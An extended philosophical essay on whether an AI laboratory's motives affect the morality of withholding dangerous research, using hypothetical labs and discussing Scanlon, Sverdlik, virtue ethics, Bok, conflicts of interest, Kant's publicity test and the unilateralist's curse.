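In "expectation" cases, people deal with someone only because they assume he has certain reasons. The rich relative may be generous only because she believes the concern for her health is genuine. In the earlier paper, Scanlon imagines telling a close friend his plans to run for office while she secretly intends to run for the same post. She wrongs him by letting him continue, even if she says nothing false.

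Summit could do this too. Suppose a university researcher who is close to discovering the same method tells Summit's directors about her unpublished work. She offers to hold it back for a year because she assumes that they are protecting the public, and they thank her and accept. She would never have made the offer if she had known that she was protecting their lead, so they wrong her by accepting an offer based on her mistake.

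Scanlon calls the role of intention in such cases "derivative", because the basic requirement is not to mislead people or exploit their mistakes about one's intentions.

### A real danger and a false reason

If Scanlon is right, Summit may have wronged people by citing safety, even though it was allowed to keep the method secret. This depends on treating the secrecy and the announcement as separate acts, which seems fair, since Summit could have said only that it would not publish. The two also call for different remedies. Summit owes people a true account of its reasons, but not the method. Forcing it to publish as a punishment for dishonesty would endanger the public.

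Summit can't defend its announcement by pointing out that the danger was real, because it misstated its reason for withholding. Ross thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie. He also thought that a weightier duty can override this one, so Summit could try to argue that the false reason helped protect the public. That would be hard to show, because refusing to publish without giving a reason would have kept the details just as safe, and might have drawn less attention from attackers than announcing that there was something dangerous to find.

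The wrong also doesn't require that anyone suffered a loss. Scanlon imagines confiding his troubles to a sympathetic listener who is secretly planning to turn them into a comic novel. He may have a complaint even if the listener never writes it. But the researcher who gave up a year of her own work has a much stronger complaint than someone who merely read Summit's announcement.

The deception and the secrecy are harder to judge separately when a laboratory uses the deception to get permission for the secrecy. Suppose again that Summit had promised its funders to publish, and that they released it from the promise because it cited safety. They agreed on a false basis, so Summit can't rely on their consent. The secrecy is still permissible if the danger is great enough to justify breaking the promise without consent. If the danger is only moderate, the secrecy itself is wrong, because Summit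 needed real consent and didn't have it. This problem doesn't arise for a laboratory that owes nobody publication.

In a dispute, whether a company was right to restrict a model and whether it gave its real reason have to be proved separately. A company can defend the restriction by showing that the model was dangerous, but that doesn't prove safety was its reason. If a critic shows that the company really wanted a commercial advantage, this counts against the company's stated reason but doesn't show that it should have released the model.

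### Can people choose their reasons?

Scanlon has another argument, which resembles Ross's. He says questions of permissibility apply only to alternatives that a person can choose between. We can choose what to do, but not what to see as a reason for doing it. If Summit's directors see the commercial lead as the only reason for secrecy, they can't simply decide to act for the public's sake.

Lillehammer attacks both steps. Someone who finds two aims equally reasonable can surely choose between them. And if we can't choose our ends because we must first judge them reasonable, we shouldn't be able to choose our means either, since we also settle on those by judging what there is good reason to do. Nothing we do as a means could then be impermissible, which is absurd. Lillehammer also asks why permissibility should require free choice at all. The traditional answer is that we can blame people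 only for what they freely choose, but Scanlon denies that impermissible acts are necessarily blameworthy.

These objections seem strong, and even some of Scanlon's allies reject the argument. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees that intentions don't affect permissibility in their own right, but thinks the argument from choice is flawed. He thinks the best evidence for the view is that attempts to prove the opposite have failed. The objections don't affect the example of the broken promise, which doesn't depend on whether we can choose our reasons.

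The argument from choice is even weaker when applied to organisations. Although a director can't stop caring about money overnight, a laboratory can let people whose pay doesn't depend on its lead over competitors decide whether to withhold research, and tell them to consider only the danger of publishing.

Matthew Hanser takes nearly the opposite view to Scanlon's. Saemi (2009) explains in *Intention and permissibility* that Hanser distinguishes between whether a kind of act is permissible and whether a particular person acts permissibly in doing it. To act permissibly, a person must act on a reason that justifies the act. Keeping a dangerous method secret may be a permissible kind of act, but Summit's directors would still act impermissibly, because they ignore the danger that justifies it.

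Saemi objects that this view makes too many harmless acts impermissible, such as sticking pins in a doll in the belief that this will kill an enemy. He also cites Thomson's story of Alfred, who gives his dying wife what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure. Thomson thinks Alfred acted permissibly, and if she is right, Hanser is wrong. But Alfred's case is a poor comparison for Summit's, because Alfred is badly motivated and also wrong about what the substance does, while Summit's directors know exactly what they are keeping secret. If Alfred had good evidence that the substance was poison, his act was wrong judged by its expected consequences, whatever his motive.

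Hanser's view faces a more serious problem if Summit's directors can't bring themselves to care about the danger. They would then act impermissibly if they withheld the method and, presumably, also if they published it. Hanser's defenders could accept that some people's motives leave them with no permissible option. Anyone who thinks people always have a permissible option must reject the view.

### Handshakes, humiliation and access lists

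Sverdlik's thesis, which he calls "Motives Matter", is that for at least one type of act, a difference in motive changes whether the act is obligatory, wrong or merely permissible. A single example would prove the thesis, and Sverdlik doesn't claim that motives usually matter. His main example, according to Pendergraft, is refusing to shake someone's hand, which is normally permissible but seems wrong if the motive is racism.

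Lillehammer gives a similar example. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and the judges threw you out in the first round. The story is true, your friends would have found out eventually, and you would have admitted it if asked, but I tell them just to humiliate you. You might reasonably think this was wrong because of why I did it. Scanlon could look for a more basic explanation, perhaps that I took advantage of your vulnerability. Lillehammer thinks none is needed, because the intention to humiliate is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and anyone who understands what is happening can already see what is wrong with it.

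Summit's secrecy is not much like either case. It isn't directed at anyone in particular, and we can describe what Summit did without mentioning its motive. The motive is also different. Sverdlik thinks even a desire for money can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, and gives prostitution as an example. Pendergraft replies that a desire for money seems neutral, unlike racism or malice, and asks how a neutral motive can make a neutral act wrong. Summit's wish to stay ahead of its competitors seems neutral in the same way.

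Vetted access comes closer. Suppose a laboratory has places for 50 outside testers and 200 qualified applicants. It has to turn away 150, so it may normally turn away any particular one. It rejects one researcher solely to humiliate her for criticising the company. Scanlon could say that this breaks an understanding that the laboratory will choose fairly, or that it frightens other critics. But suppose nobody expected a fair selection and there are no other critics. Many people would still think it wrong to exclude her, which supports Lillehammer. Scanlon's defenders can reply that these people are condemning the laboratory's attitude and mistaking this for a judgement of the act. The two sides disagree about when an explanation is basic enough to need no further explanation, and another example is unlikely to settle that.

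### When a motive changes the consequences

Sverdlik thinks consequentialism explains his examples best, even though it may seem the theory least likely to support him. He argues that the main Kantian and virtue-ethical theories either deny that motives matter, at least in the handshake case, or make right and wrong depend too much on people's states of mind.

Sverdlik has to answer the argument, which he tentatively attributes to Mill, that motives don't make acts right or wrong because only consequences do, and a motive is a cause of an act, not one of its consequences. One of the two mistakes he finds in this argument is that it overlooks any value in the act itself. Suppose that publishing a result would do 12 units of good and withholding it 10, but that the motive for withholding it is worth 3 units in itself. Withholding is then the better choice, with a total of 13 units. Sverdlik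 finds it more plausible, however, that motives have no value of their own.

The other mistake is to assume that a motive has no further effect once the act begins. Motives guide how people act. Someone who kills for revenge may leave the victim's wallet behind, while someone who kills out of greed will take it. People also care why others do things. Sverdlik imagines two teenage girls deciding whether to visit their grandmother. In each case, staying away would produce 5 units of happiness in total. The first girl enjoys playing cards with her grandmother, and her visit would produce 20. The second would go only out of duty and be visibly miserable, which would spoil the visit for herself and her grandmother and produce −10. A utilitarian should therefore say that the first girl ought to visit and the second ought not to.

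The same thing could happen with withholding if the two laboratories took different precautions. Suppose that rediscovery takes nine months, and that Haven privately warns the people who would have to build defences, while Summit tells nobody for fear of helping competitors. With the earlier numbers, the warning reduces the yearly loss to defenders from 3 to 1. Haven's secrecy is then worth 0.75 × (10 − 4 − 1) − 3 = +0.75 and Summit's is worth 0.75 × (10 − 4 − 3) − 3 = −0.75, so their different motives have led to different verdicts.

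Mill could accept this. He held that a motive, "when it makes no difference in the act, makes none in the morality", and here the motive does make a difference in the act, since one laboratory warns defenders and the other doesn't. Summit could also have sent the warning without changing its motive. So the calculation shows that motives can have morally important effects, which hardly anyone denies. Sverdlik's opponents can still deny that a motive ever makes an act wrong apart from those effects.

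Sverdlik's theory implies that a perfectly concealed motive, one that changes neither how someone acts nor how anyone responds, can't make an act wrong. A racist's refusal to shake hands would be wrong only if the racism showed in some way. Pendergraft finds this odd, and Sverdlik admits that it is a drawback. The original example of Haven and Summit is such a case, because the laboratories take the same precautions and their secrecy has the same effects. Even Sverdlik, who defends the moral importance of motives, would have to judge both acts the same way.

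Real companies can seldom hide their motives so well, since employees often know them and may talk to journalists. Consequentialism still seems to imply that a company could make its secrecy permissible by hiding its motive better. A consequentialist can reply that no company can be sure of keeping its motive secret, so the risk of exposure counts against the decision from the start.

### Judging motives by their effects

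One can also ask which motives people should have. Adams (1976), in *Motive utilitarianism*, examined the view that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful. Adams noted that the best motives can lead people to act wrongly by ordinary utilitarian standards. In his example, Jack is so enthralled by the cathedral at Chartres that he stays too long, looking at carvings he doesn't much enjoy, which inconveniences him later. By those standards he should have left earlier, but he would probably have enjoyed the whole visit less if he had been intent on making the best use of every minute.

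A laboratory influences its employees' motives through what it rewards. Suppose it produces twenty results a year, one of which is dangerous. If it rewards secrecy, its staff always withhold the dangerous result, but they also withhold ten harmless ones. If it rewards openness, they publish all the harmless results but recognise and withhold the dangerous one only half the time. Suppose also that withholding the dangerous result is worth 60 and withholding a harmless one loses 4. Secrecy then yields 60 − 40 = 20 a year and openness yields 30 on average, so openness is the better motive, even though it leads staff to publish the dangerous result half the time. But if withholding the dangerous result is worth 100, secrecy yields 60 and openness 50. Under motive utilitarianism, rewarding secrecy is therefore better only when the additional dangerous results withheld would do more harm than the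 lost harmless results would do good.

Sverdlik's chapter notes that Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore distinguished the usefulness of a motive from the usefulness of praising it. Self-interest does society a lot of good, but people already have plenty of it, so there is little need to encourage it. Similarly, a laboratory in a competitive industry has commercial reasons for secrecy whether or not it rewards its staff for keeping secrets. Rewarding openness may therefore do more good than rewarding secrecy, even if some secrecy is valuable.

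By this standard, Haven's motive is probably better than Summit's, because over the years it would lead to better choices about what to withhold. But that doesn't mean Summit was wrong to withhold this particular method, just as Jack's admirable enthusiasm didn't make it right for him to stay so long.

Adams himself was inclined to reject motive utilitarianism. In a passage quoted in *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020), he doubts that we get a morality at all if we judge acts, motives and consciences separately by their usefulness. In a morality, a good conscience has to fit the acts that count as right, and the most useful conscience may not fit them. For example, researchers who feel guilty about every secret might do the most good over their careers, but they would feel guilty about withholding Haven's method even if that were the right thing to do. Their laboratory could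 hardly tell them that the guilt was undeserved, because they might then stop feeling it.

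## What withholding shows about character

Mill and Ross would judge Summit's act separately from its directors, whereas virtue ethicists start with the directors' character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as an excellent and deeply rooted trait of character, which affects what a person notices and feels as well as what she does. Some virtue ethicists, including Rosalind Hursthouse and Michael Slote, use such traits to explain what makes an act right. Hursthouse and Slote do so in different ways and would disagree about Summit.

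### Hursthouse and Slote on the two laboratories

Hursthouse (1991), in *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, counts an action as right exactly when a virtuous person in the same situation would do it. She later added "characteristically", because even virtuous people sometimes act out of character. Honest, public-spirited directors with Summit's method and evidence would keep the method secret for a year if the danger were serious enough. Summit did the same, so by this test its secrecy was right, whatever its directors wanted.

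Slote looks at the motives people actually have. Van Zyl's *In defence of agent-based virtue ethics* formulates Slote's view as the claim that an act is right if and only if it expresses a virtuous motive, or at least doesn't express a vicious one. By this standard, Haven acted rightly. Summit's wish to stay ahead isn't vicious in itself, but Slote counts indifference to humanity as a bad motive. Since the danger to the public played no part in the directors' decision, he would probably say they acted wrongly.

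Hursthouse's fuller account of acting virtuously brings her closer to Slote, because it requires acting for the right reasons. Van Zyl (2009), in *Accidental Rightness*, imagines a doctor, Joe, who saves a choking diner to show off. A virtuous doctor would help a choking man, but not to show off, so whether Joe did what a virtuous doctor would do depends on how we describe his act. He still didn't act virtuously in Hursthouse's sense, because he acted for the wrong reason. Van Zyl thinks the dispute over Joe is verbal. Virtue ethicists tend to call an act "right" when it deserves praise, while their opponents use the word for acts that fulfil an obligation. Both sides could agree that Summit's secrecy was permissible but had little moral worth.

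Slote has a further problem, because he also wants to say what badly motivated people ought to do. He says that a prosecutor who tries to convict a defendant out of malice acts wrongly but still has a duty to prosecute, since not prosecuting would show too little concern for his job. Michael Brady objects that this is paradoxical. If people have a duty to do whatever it would be wrong not to do, the prosecutor has a duty to prosecute and, given his malice, a duty not to. Summit is in the same position, because its directors would show indifference to the public whether they published or withheld.

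*Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* examines a repair by Daniel Doviak. He gives each virtue that an act expresses a score from 0 to 1 and each vice a score from 0 to −1. The right act is the available one with the highest total. If Summit's directors would score −0.3 for secrecy and −0.7 for publishing without caring who got hurt, secrecy is right. But if they could also have kept the method secret out of a wish to look responsible, which scores −0.2, their actual choice becomes wrong. It seems unreasonable to condemn that choice only because a slightly less bad motive was available for the same secrecy.

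Van Zyl's own repair is better. We work out what people ought to do by asking what a virtuous person would characteristically choose, and use people's actual motives only to assess what they did. Summit ought to have withheld the method, but it acted wrongly because it did so for bad reasons. This avoids the paradox but leaves little practical disagreement with Hursthouse, since on both theories the directors ought to keep the method secret.

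Summit's announcement is a harder case for Hursthouse. Virtuous directors would have withheld the method for safety and could truthfully have said so. Summit's directors used the same words, so her formula seems to approve of their misleading statement. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, discuss the general problem that people with faults sometimes need to do things no virtuous person would need to do. They consider asking instead what an informed and virtuous person would want the actual agent to do. Such a person would want Summit's directors to keep the method secret without claiming that safety was their reason.

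Copp and Sobel also object to both theories. If you can easily save someone from drowning, you ought to because she will otherwise die, and a virtuous person would want you to for the same reason. Similarly, Haven ought to withhold its method because criminals would use it. Good directors are alert to that danger, but their virtue isn't what makes secrecy right. This seems correct, and if it is, character can't replace an assessment of the danger. It still affects how well a laboratory makes that assessment and what it is likely to do next.

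### What the virtues ask of a researcher

Outsiders can learn little about character from one decision to withhold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is reckless to credit someone with a virtue on the basis of one act, or even several similar ones, without knowing the reasons for them. A company that restricts a model when this suits its business may be acting out of caution or only out of commercial interest. How it behaves when caution would cost it money is better evidence of its character.

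On the encyclopedia's account, an honest person has a strong reason not to say something if it would be a lie, but only a weaker reason to say something because it is true. This is less strict than the inscription on Einstein's statue in Washington, quoted by Resnik in *Some recent challenges to openness and freedom in scientific publication*, which says that one "must not conceal any part of what one has recognized to be true." An honest researcher can therefore keep a dangerous method to herself, but she can't give safety as her reason when it isn't. Selective silence can also mislead, for example if a laboratory published only the safety tests its model passed. By contrast, The MIT Press Reader's *Scientific Integrity and the Ethics of 'Utter Honesty'* points out that leaving uninteresting failed studies unpublished is no more dishonest than leaving uninteresting successes unpublished.

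A researcher also needs humility about her own forecast. People who have spent years on a method may overestimate its danger because they overestimate its importance, or underestimate the danger because they want to publish. A humble researcher therefore won't always choose secrecy, but she has reason to ask someone likely to disagree with her, such as a security engineer who would have to manage without the result.

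Withholding and publishing may also both take courage. One researcher has to tell her manager that a profitable model isn't ready for release, while another has to publish when her colleagues consider openness irresponsible. For virtue ethicists, how admirable the choice is depends on what makes it difficult. Holding back a paper is especially admirable when you could lose your job for it, but less so when the only difficulty is your own craving for fame, because a better person wouldn't have had to struggle.

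Justice concerns the people who go without the result. A laboratory that profits from using a tool it keeps from everyone else has more to justify than one that doesn't use the tool either. The laboratory that profits could share some of the benefit, for instance by running the tool on hospitals' software and reporting the flaws to them. In *Secrets* (1982), according to an excerpt in *Bok*, the philosopher Sissela Bok proposes a presumption that any control over secrecy that is legitimate for some people should be legitimate for all, unless there are special considerations. A laboratory that claims the right to withhold its own results should therefore be slow to condemn a competitor for doing the same.

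Practical wisdom is the virtue that ties these together. It is the understanding that enables people with good intentions to act well. It comes with experience and includes seeing which features of a situation matter most. Someone who has it fits the restriction to the danger. If only one step of a method is dangerous, she removes it and publishes the rest. If a flaw affects one company's software, she tells that company, because she won't hide a painful truth from the people who most need to know it.

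### Bok on what secrecy does to its keepers

Bok doesn't think secrecy is always wrong. Kirkus Reviews quotes her view that it "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice". Secrecy can guard intimacy and creativity, but it tends to spread and invite abuse. *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, a review of the book, explains her argument that a group that keeps secrets prevents outsiders from discussing and assessing important matters. Its members often come to exaggerate their own importance, and their judgement suffers. So even a laboratory that starts with good motives may become worse at deciding what to withhold.

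The alchemists may be an example. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* cites a historian's account that they kept their knowledge secret mainly because wicked men would probably abuse the power it gave. They took this responsibility seriously. But nobody could turn lead into gold by alchemy, and open criticism might have shown them sooner that their knowledge gave them no such power.

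Catholic Answers' *Is there too much secrecy in the Church?* describes how bishops and religious superiors hushed up sexual abuse by priests, which enabled the priests to abuse again. It maintains that, with few exceptions, these bishops and superiors were intelligent and conscientious people who thought they were acting for the good of the Church. They also wanted to avoid scandal and huge settlements. Withholding a scientific method is very different from hiding crimes, but the example shows that people can sincerely believe they are right to keep a secret that does terrible harm.

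In a 1995 experiment on how self-interest affects people's reading of evidence, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same materials from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy. When the students learned their roles before reading the materials, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants' on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The students seem to have interpreted the evidence in their own favour as they read it, despite the bonus for accuracy.

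This suggests that Summit's directors might come to sincerely believe they were protecting the public. As a precaution against this, a laboratory could ask someone to assess a method's danger before telling them what the method is worth commercially.

The students weren't keeping a secret, so their bias supports only Bok's point about self-deception. A experiment Philip Tetlock published in 1983 is closer to her point about criticism. He gave people the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, but those told before reading that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence made little difference. If the same is true of laboratories, a review that begins after the directors have made up their minds may come too late to improve their judgement.

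Secrecy may also discourage internal criticism. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of groups whose members depend on one another's approval. To keep their judgement independent, members have to ask for justifications and test alternatives in view of their colleagues. Where such questions are rare, colleagues mistake them for opposition and stop cooperating. Fewer people then keep up the habit, so questions become rarer still. This can happen in the model without anyone being hostile. An employee of a secretive laboratory who asks whether a method is really dangerous might similarly seem disloyal, although the model alone can't show how often this happens.

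Insiders may also overlook what outsiders lose. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argues that a software developer may undervalue the benefits that openness brings to other people's systems. It also notes that inside experts face less criticism when the details are hidden.

These dangers depend on how a laboratory keeps its secret. If Haven shows the method to several independent critics and listens to them, it has kept out criminals without keeping out criticism. Bok's argument is strongest against long and routine secrecy, such as GCHQ's two decades of silence after the public had learned of public-key cryptography. (She also proposes a publicity test, which asks whether the keepers could defend their practice in public, but that is mainly a test of procedure.)

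### Can a company have motives or virtues?

So far Haven's directors have all wanted the same thing, but people in a real company may have different motives. The security team may want to stop criminals, the sales team to stay ahead of competitors, and the lawyers to avoid a lawsuit. If a critic calls a restriction at Anthropic or OpenAI commercial and a defender calls it responsible, both might be right about some of the staff. It is then unclear whose motive counts as the company's.

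The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. An organisation qualifies if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Its beliefs depend on those of its members but can differ from what the majority believes. Suppose three directors agree to withhold a method only if it is dangerous and secrecy would keep it from criminals.

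| | Is it dangerous? | Would secrecy work? | Withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the company's three directors think the method is dangerous and a majority think secrecy would work, but a majority also oppose withholding it. If the company follows the majority on all three questions, it contradicts itself. It could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and accepting what follows, but it would then withhold the method even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that we can't always infer a group's attitude to a question from its members' attitudes to that question.

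Critics think this doesn't make the company a moral agent. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argues that talk of a corporation's intentions is a figure of speech, and that only the people who bring about its acts are morally responsible for them. Blaming the company could let those people escape blame. List and Pettit have the opposite worry, that blaming only individuals may leave nobody with enough of the blame for some harms.

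The table shows how a company can reach a judgement of its own, but it doesn't show that the company has a motive. The best candidate for a company's motive is the reason its decisions respond to. If the company would drop a restriction once its security team withdrew its warning, even though its sales team still wanted secrecy, safety is a good description of its motive. This is a claim about how the company works, so it can be true even if some employees hope to profit.

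Virtue is harder to attribute to a company than to a person. An honest person is distressed by her own lies and pleased when honesty succeeds, and we have little reason to think a company feels anything. But a company can have something like the other parts of a virtue. It can hire candid people, promote those who bring bad news and keep to these practices when its leaders change. People in organisations often hoard information and tell their boss what they think he wants to hear (Harvard Business Review, 2009). A company that has overcome these habits is honest in a sense that matters to outsiders, because they can rely on it. Hursthouse's formula is easier to apply here than Slote's, because we can consider what virtuous directors would do without having to find a single motive behind what the company did.

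### Uncertainty and well-meant mistakes

Suppose a researcher's method has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Critics of virtue ethics complain that telling her to be wise and just doesn't tell her whether to publish. Hursthouse replies that every virtue yields an instruction and every vice a prohibition. The researcher can ask whether publishing would be reckless, or whether secrecy would be selfish. If both answers are yes, she may have misunderstood what one of the virtues requires in this case. Hursthouse observes that "There are youthful mathematical geniuses, but rarely, if ever, youthful moral geniuses", and denies that a moral theory should make such questions easy enough for any clever adolescent to answer.

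She also accepts that two virtuous people may face the same choice and act differently without either being wrong. For example, one might take her father off life support and the other might not. By the same reasoning, one careful laboratory might publish the method and another might withhold it.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a formula, but relying on experience is difficult when the technology is new. Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, points out that a just and generous person may still lack practical wisdom in a field she doesn't know, such as medicine. An AI researcher whose model can design viruses should therefore consult virologists before relying on her own judgement. That is real guidance on how to reach a decision, but she will still have to estimate how long rediscovery would take and how much harm secrecy would prevent. Virtue ethicists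 can welcome this, since a person who ignored the consequences would be reckless.

The other standard objection is that good people can do great harm. Virtue ethicists reply that good intentions aren't enough for virtue. We seldom blame children for hurting people they mean to help, but adults are at fault if they do so because they were thoughtless or assumed that what suited them would suit everyone. A well-meaning laboratory would likewise be at fault if it withheld a result without asking who needed it.

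Withholding research can cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose a laboratory consults widely and then withholds a tool for finding software flaws. The feared misuse would never have happened, but during the delay criminals exploit flaws that the tool would have found. Slote would say that the laboratory did nothing morally wrong, because someone who makes every effort to learn the facts can't be criticised as immoral, however badly things turn out. Under Hursthouse's formula, the laboratory also did nothing morally wrong if virtuous people with the same evidence would have withheld the tool.

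Swanton disagrees. She thinks a right act has to be virtuous overall, and that an act is virtuous in a given respect only if it achieves the aim of that virtue. One of her examples is a group of wise and benevolent policymakers who restrict genetically modified food because its dangers are unknown. If the food turns out to be safe, their caution may have denied people cheaper and more plentiful food, the sort of thing benevolence aims to provide. On her view, the laboratory's decision could likewise be blameless but not right.

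Swanton's view resembles judging by actual consequences, and it has the same drawback for anyone deciding what to do, because the laboratory couldn't have known that it was missing its aim. The laboratory's response to discovering the mistake reveals more about its character. A laboratory that cares about the public will release the tool and admit it was wrong, even if this embarrasses the people who called the tool dangerous.

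## Judging by how the decision was made

The procedural view is that we should judge a decision to withhold research mainly by facts such as who made it, what evidence they had, whom they consulted and whether anyone could have overruled them. These are easier to find out than the motives of Haven's and Summit's directors, which outsiders can't see, or the effects of a year of secrecy, which nobody could know when the directors chose it.

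People hold this view for two reasons. Some think careful procedures tend to produce better decisions, so the procedure is evidence of how good the decision is. Others think a laboratory owes a fair process to everyone who has to live with the danger or go without the result. If a brilliant director decides alone and gets it right, the first group has little reason to object, but the second can still object that the people affected were denied a fair process.

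Haven and Summit took the same precautions and consulted the same people, so a proceduralist has to judge their secrecy the same way, whatever their motives. In practice this is a small drawback, because outsiders seldom have good evidence about motives.

### Conflicts of interest

The argument is best developed in medicine. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set it out in a 1993 article on financial conflicts of interest, and the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* draws on his work. In this sense, a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or recognition, will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if she never thinks about them. Pointing this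 out describes her situation without accusing her of anything.

Doctors often reply that they would never let money influence them. The National Academies answer that outsiders usually can't establish someone's motives, that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive, and that the motives of institutions are even more obscure. Other doctors say that people should judge their decisions and ignore their finances. But most of the people affected can't judge the decisions, and experts may be able to only after the damage has occurred. Many decisions are also close calls, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the person deciding.

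These answers apply even more strongly to withheld research. Other scientists can check a published drug trial for mistakes, but Haven's critics can't examine a method that Haven has kept secret.

Haven has the same conflict of interest as Summit, since a year of secrecy will also put it ahead of its competitors. The National Academies judge how severe a conflict is by how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. They also consider how much harm could result and whether the person answers to anyone. If the lead is worth a great deal, the directors decide alone and the method threatens thousands of businesses, both laboratories have a severe conflict. They could reduce it by giving the decision to people with no stake in the lead, or by letting an outside reviewer who is also free of conflicts overrule the directors.

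Interests other than money matter too. A safety researcher known for discovering dangers has a reason to see danger in a new result, and a colleague who wants a famous paper has a reason to see none. Conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, lists pressures both to publish and to withhold. Researchers need publications for their careers, and a company can gain market power by giving away software that others come to rely on. But secrecy protects a competitive advantage, and not publishing can be tempting because it seems safer. So a reviewer worried about conflicts of interest shouldn't assume that secrecy is the self-interested choice.

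People with a conflict of interest can still be useful. The National Academies would sometimes let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help develop it, if developing it safely requires her expertise. The researchers who invented Haven's method probably understand it best, so reviewers should question them at length but don't have to give them a vote.

### The publicity test

Bok's test, whether the keepers of a secret could defend their practice in public, resembles one that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant considered an action affecting other people's rights wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The test applies to the maxim, so the action itself can remain secret. A maxim that passes may still be wrong for other reasons.

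Haven could announce that it withholds methods criminals could use until defenders are ready. Summit could announce that it keeps valuable methods from its competitors, as many companies do. But Summit couldn't announce that it will cite safety whenever it wants to protect its lead, because nobody would believe it the next time it cited safety. Summit fails the test because of its misleading statement, not its secrecy.

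It is less clear what makes a maxim incompatible with publicity. In one of Kant's examples, a large state wants to annex a small one. If it announced its principle, other small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a state too powerful to resist could announce its plan and carry it out anyway, and that police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there. If a maxim is wrong whenever announcing it would defeat its purpose, the test would permit the powerful state's annexation but condemn the police raid.

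It seems better to ask whether a reasonable public would accept the general rule. People can accept that police carry out raids without warning. They might even accept that officials may sometimes refuse to say whether a document exists (a "Glomar response" in American law), if the public has debated the permissible grounds and someone checks how officials use them. A laboratory could publish a similar rule for results that would help attackers even if they learned only that the results existed.

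John Rawls made publicity a requirement in his theory of justice, in which people choose principles for their society knowing that everyone will be aware of them. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends a similar requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching to others and for justifying our behaviour to them.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed. In a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he argued that it may be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, because an open exception to a moral rule can weaken the rule. He compared lying with celibacy, either of which would be disastrous if everyone practised it. People can safely be told that celibacy is permissible, since most will want to marry anyway, but if they came to think that lying was permissible, they would become less reluctant to lie. He added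 that this doctrine should be kept fairly secret too.

In ordinary withholding, a laboratory can keep a method secret while publishing the rule it follows. Sidgwick's view matters when the rule is secret too. Suppose laboratories have agreed to report every dangerous result to a review panel. Haven suspects that a member of the panel would leak its latest result, so it secretly breaks the agreement. If it did so openly, other laboratories would make the same excuse with less justification. Sidgwick could say that Haven is right to break the agreement only because nobody will find out.

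The philosopher Bernard Williams called this kind of thinking "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They accept that consequentialism sometimes makes it right to do secretly what we shouldn't do or recommend openly. According to Hooker, they also accept that there are usually strong reasons for openness about ethics. Hooker objects that on such a view an act can be right even though others ought to blame and punish the person who did it. A consequentialist can reply that blame and punishment are further acts with their own consequences.

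In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi (2021) thinks many of the usual objections beg the question in this way. His own objection is that a moral theory has to justify the burdens it places on people. Whether a burden is justified depends partly on what the people who bear it can accept, and they can't consider whether to accept it if the theory is hidden from them. In the example, hospitals might be among those at risk if Haven is wrong about the panel. They know much better than Haven how they would cope with an attack, but they can't object to an exception they don't know about.

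Sidgwick may be right that such exceptions exist. But a laboratory that thinks it has found one must trust its own judgement, often with money at stake, and nobody else can correct its mistakes. A consequentialist therefore has good reason to support a rule against secret exceptions, even if the rule is occasionally wrong. Haven could avoid most of the problem by telling the head of the panel about the suspected leak.

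### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse gets worse quickly as more laboratories hold the same dangerous result. Suppose that five laboratories decide independently and each has a 10% chance of releasing the result by mistake. Each has a 90% chance of withholding it, so the chance that all five do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore 41%. For n laboratories, each with probability p of releasing by mistake, the chance is

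1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With twenty laboratories it would be 88%, even though each is as careful as before.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the curse its name. In its model, everyone wants to do what is best for the public, and each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. The action goes ahead if just the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile. So, unlike a conflict of interest, the curse can't be fixed by finding people with better motives.

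One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out he changed his mind, fearing a German bomb, and by their account this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case shows how much can depend on one person's estimate, though it doesn't prove he was wrong to speak.

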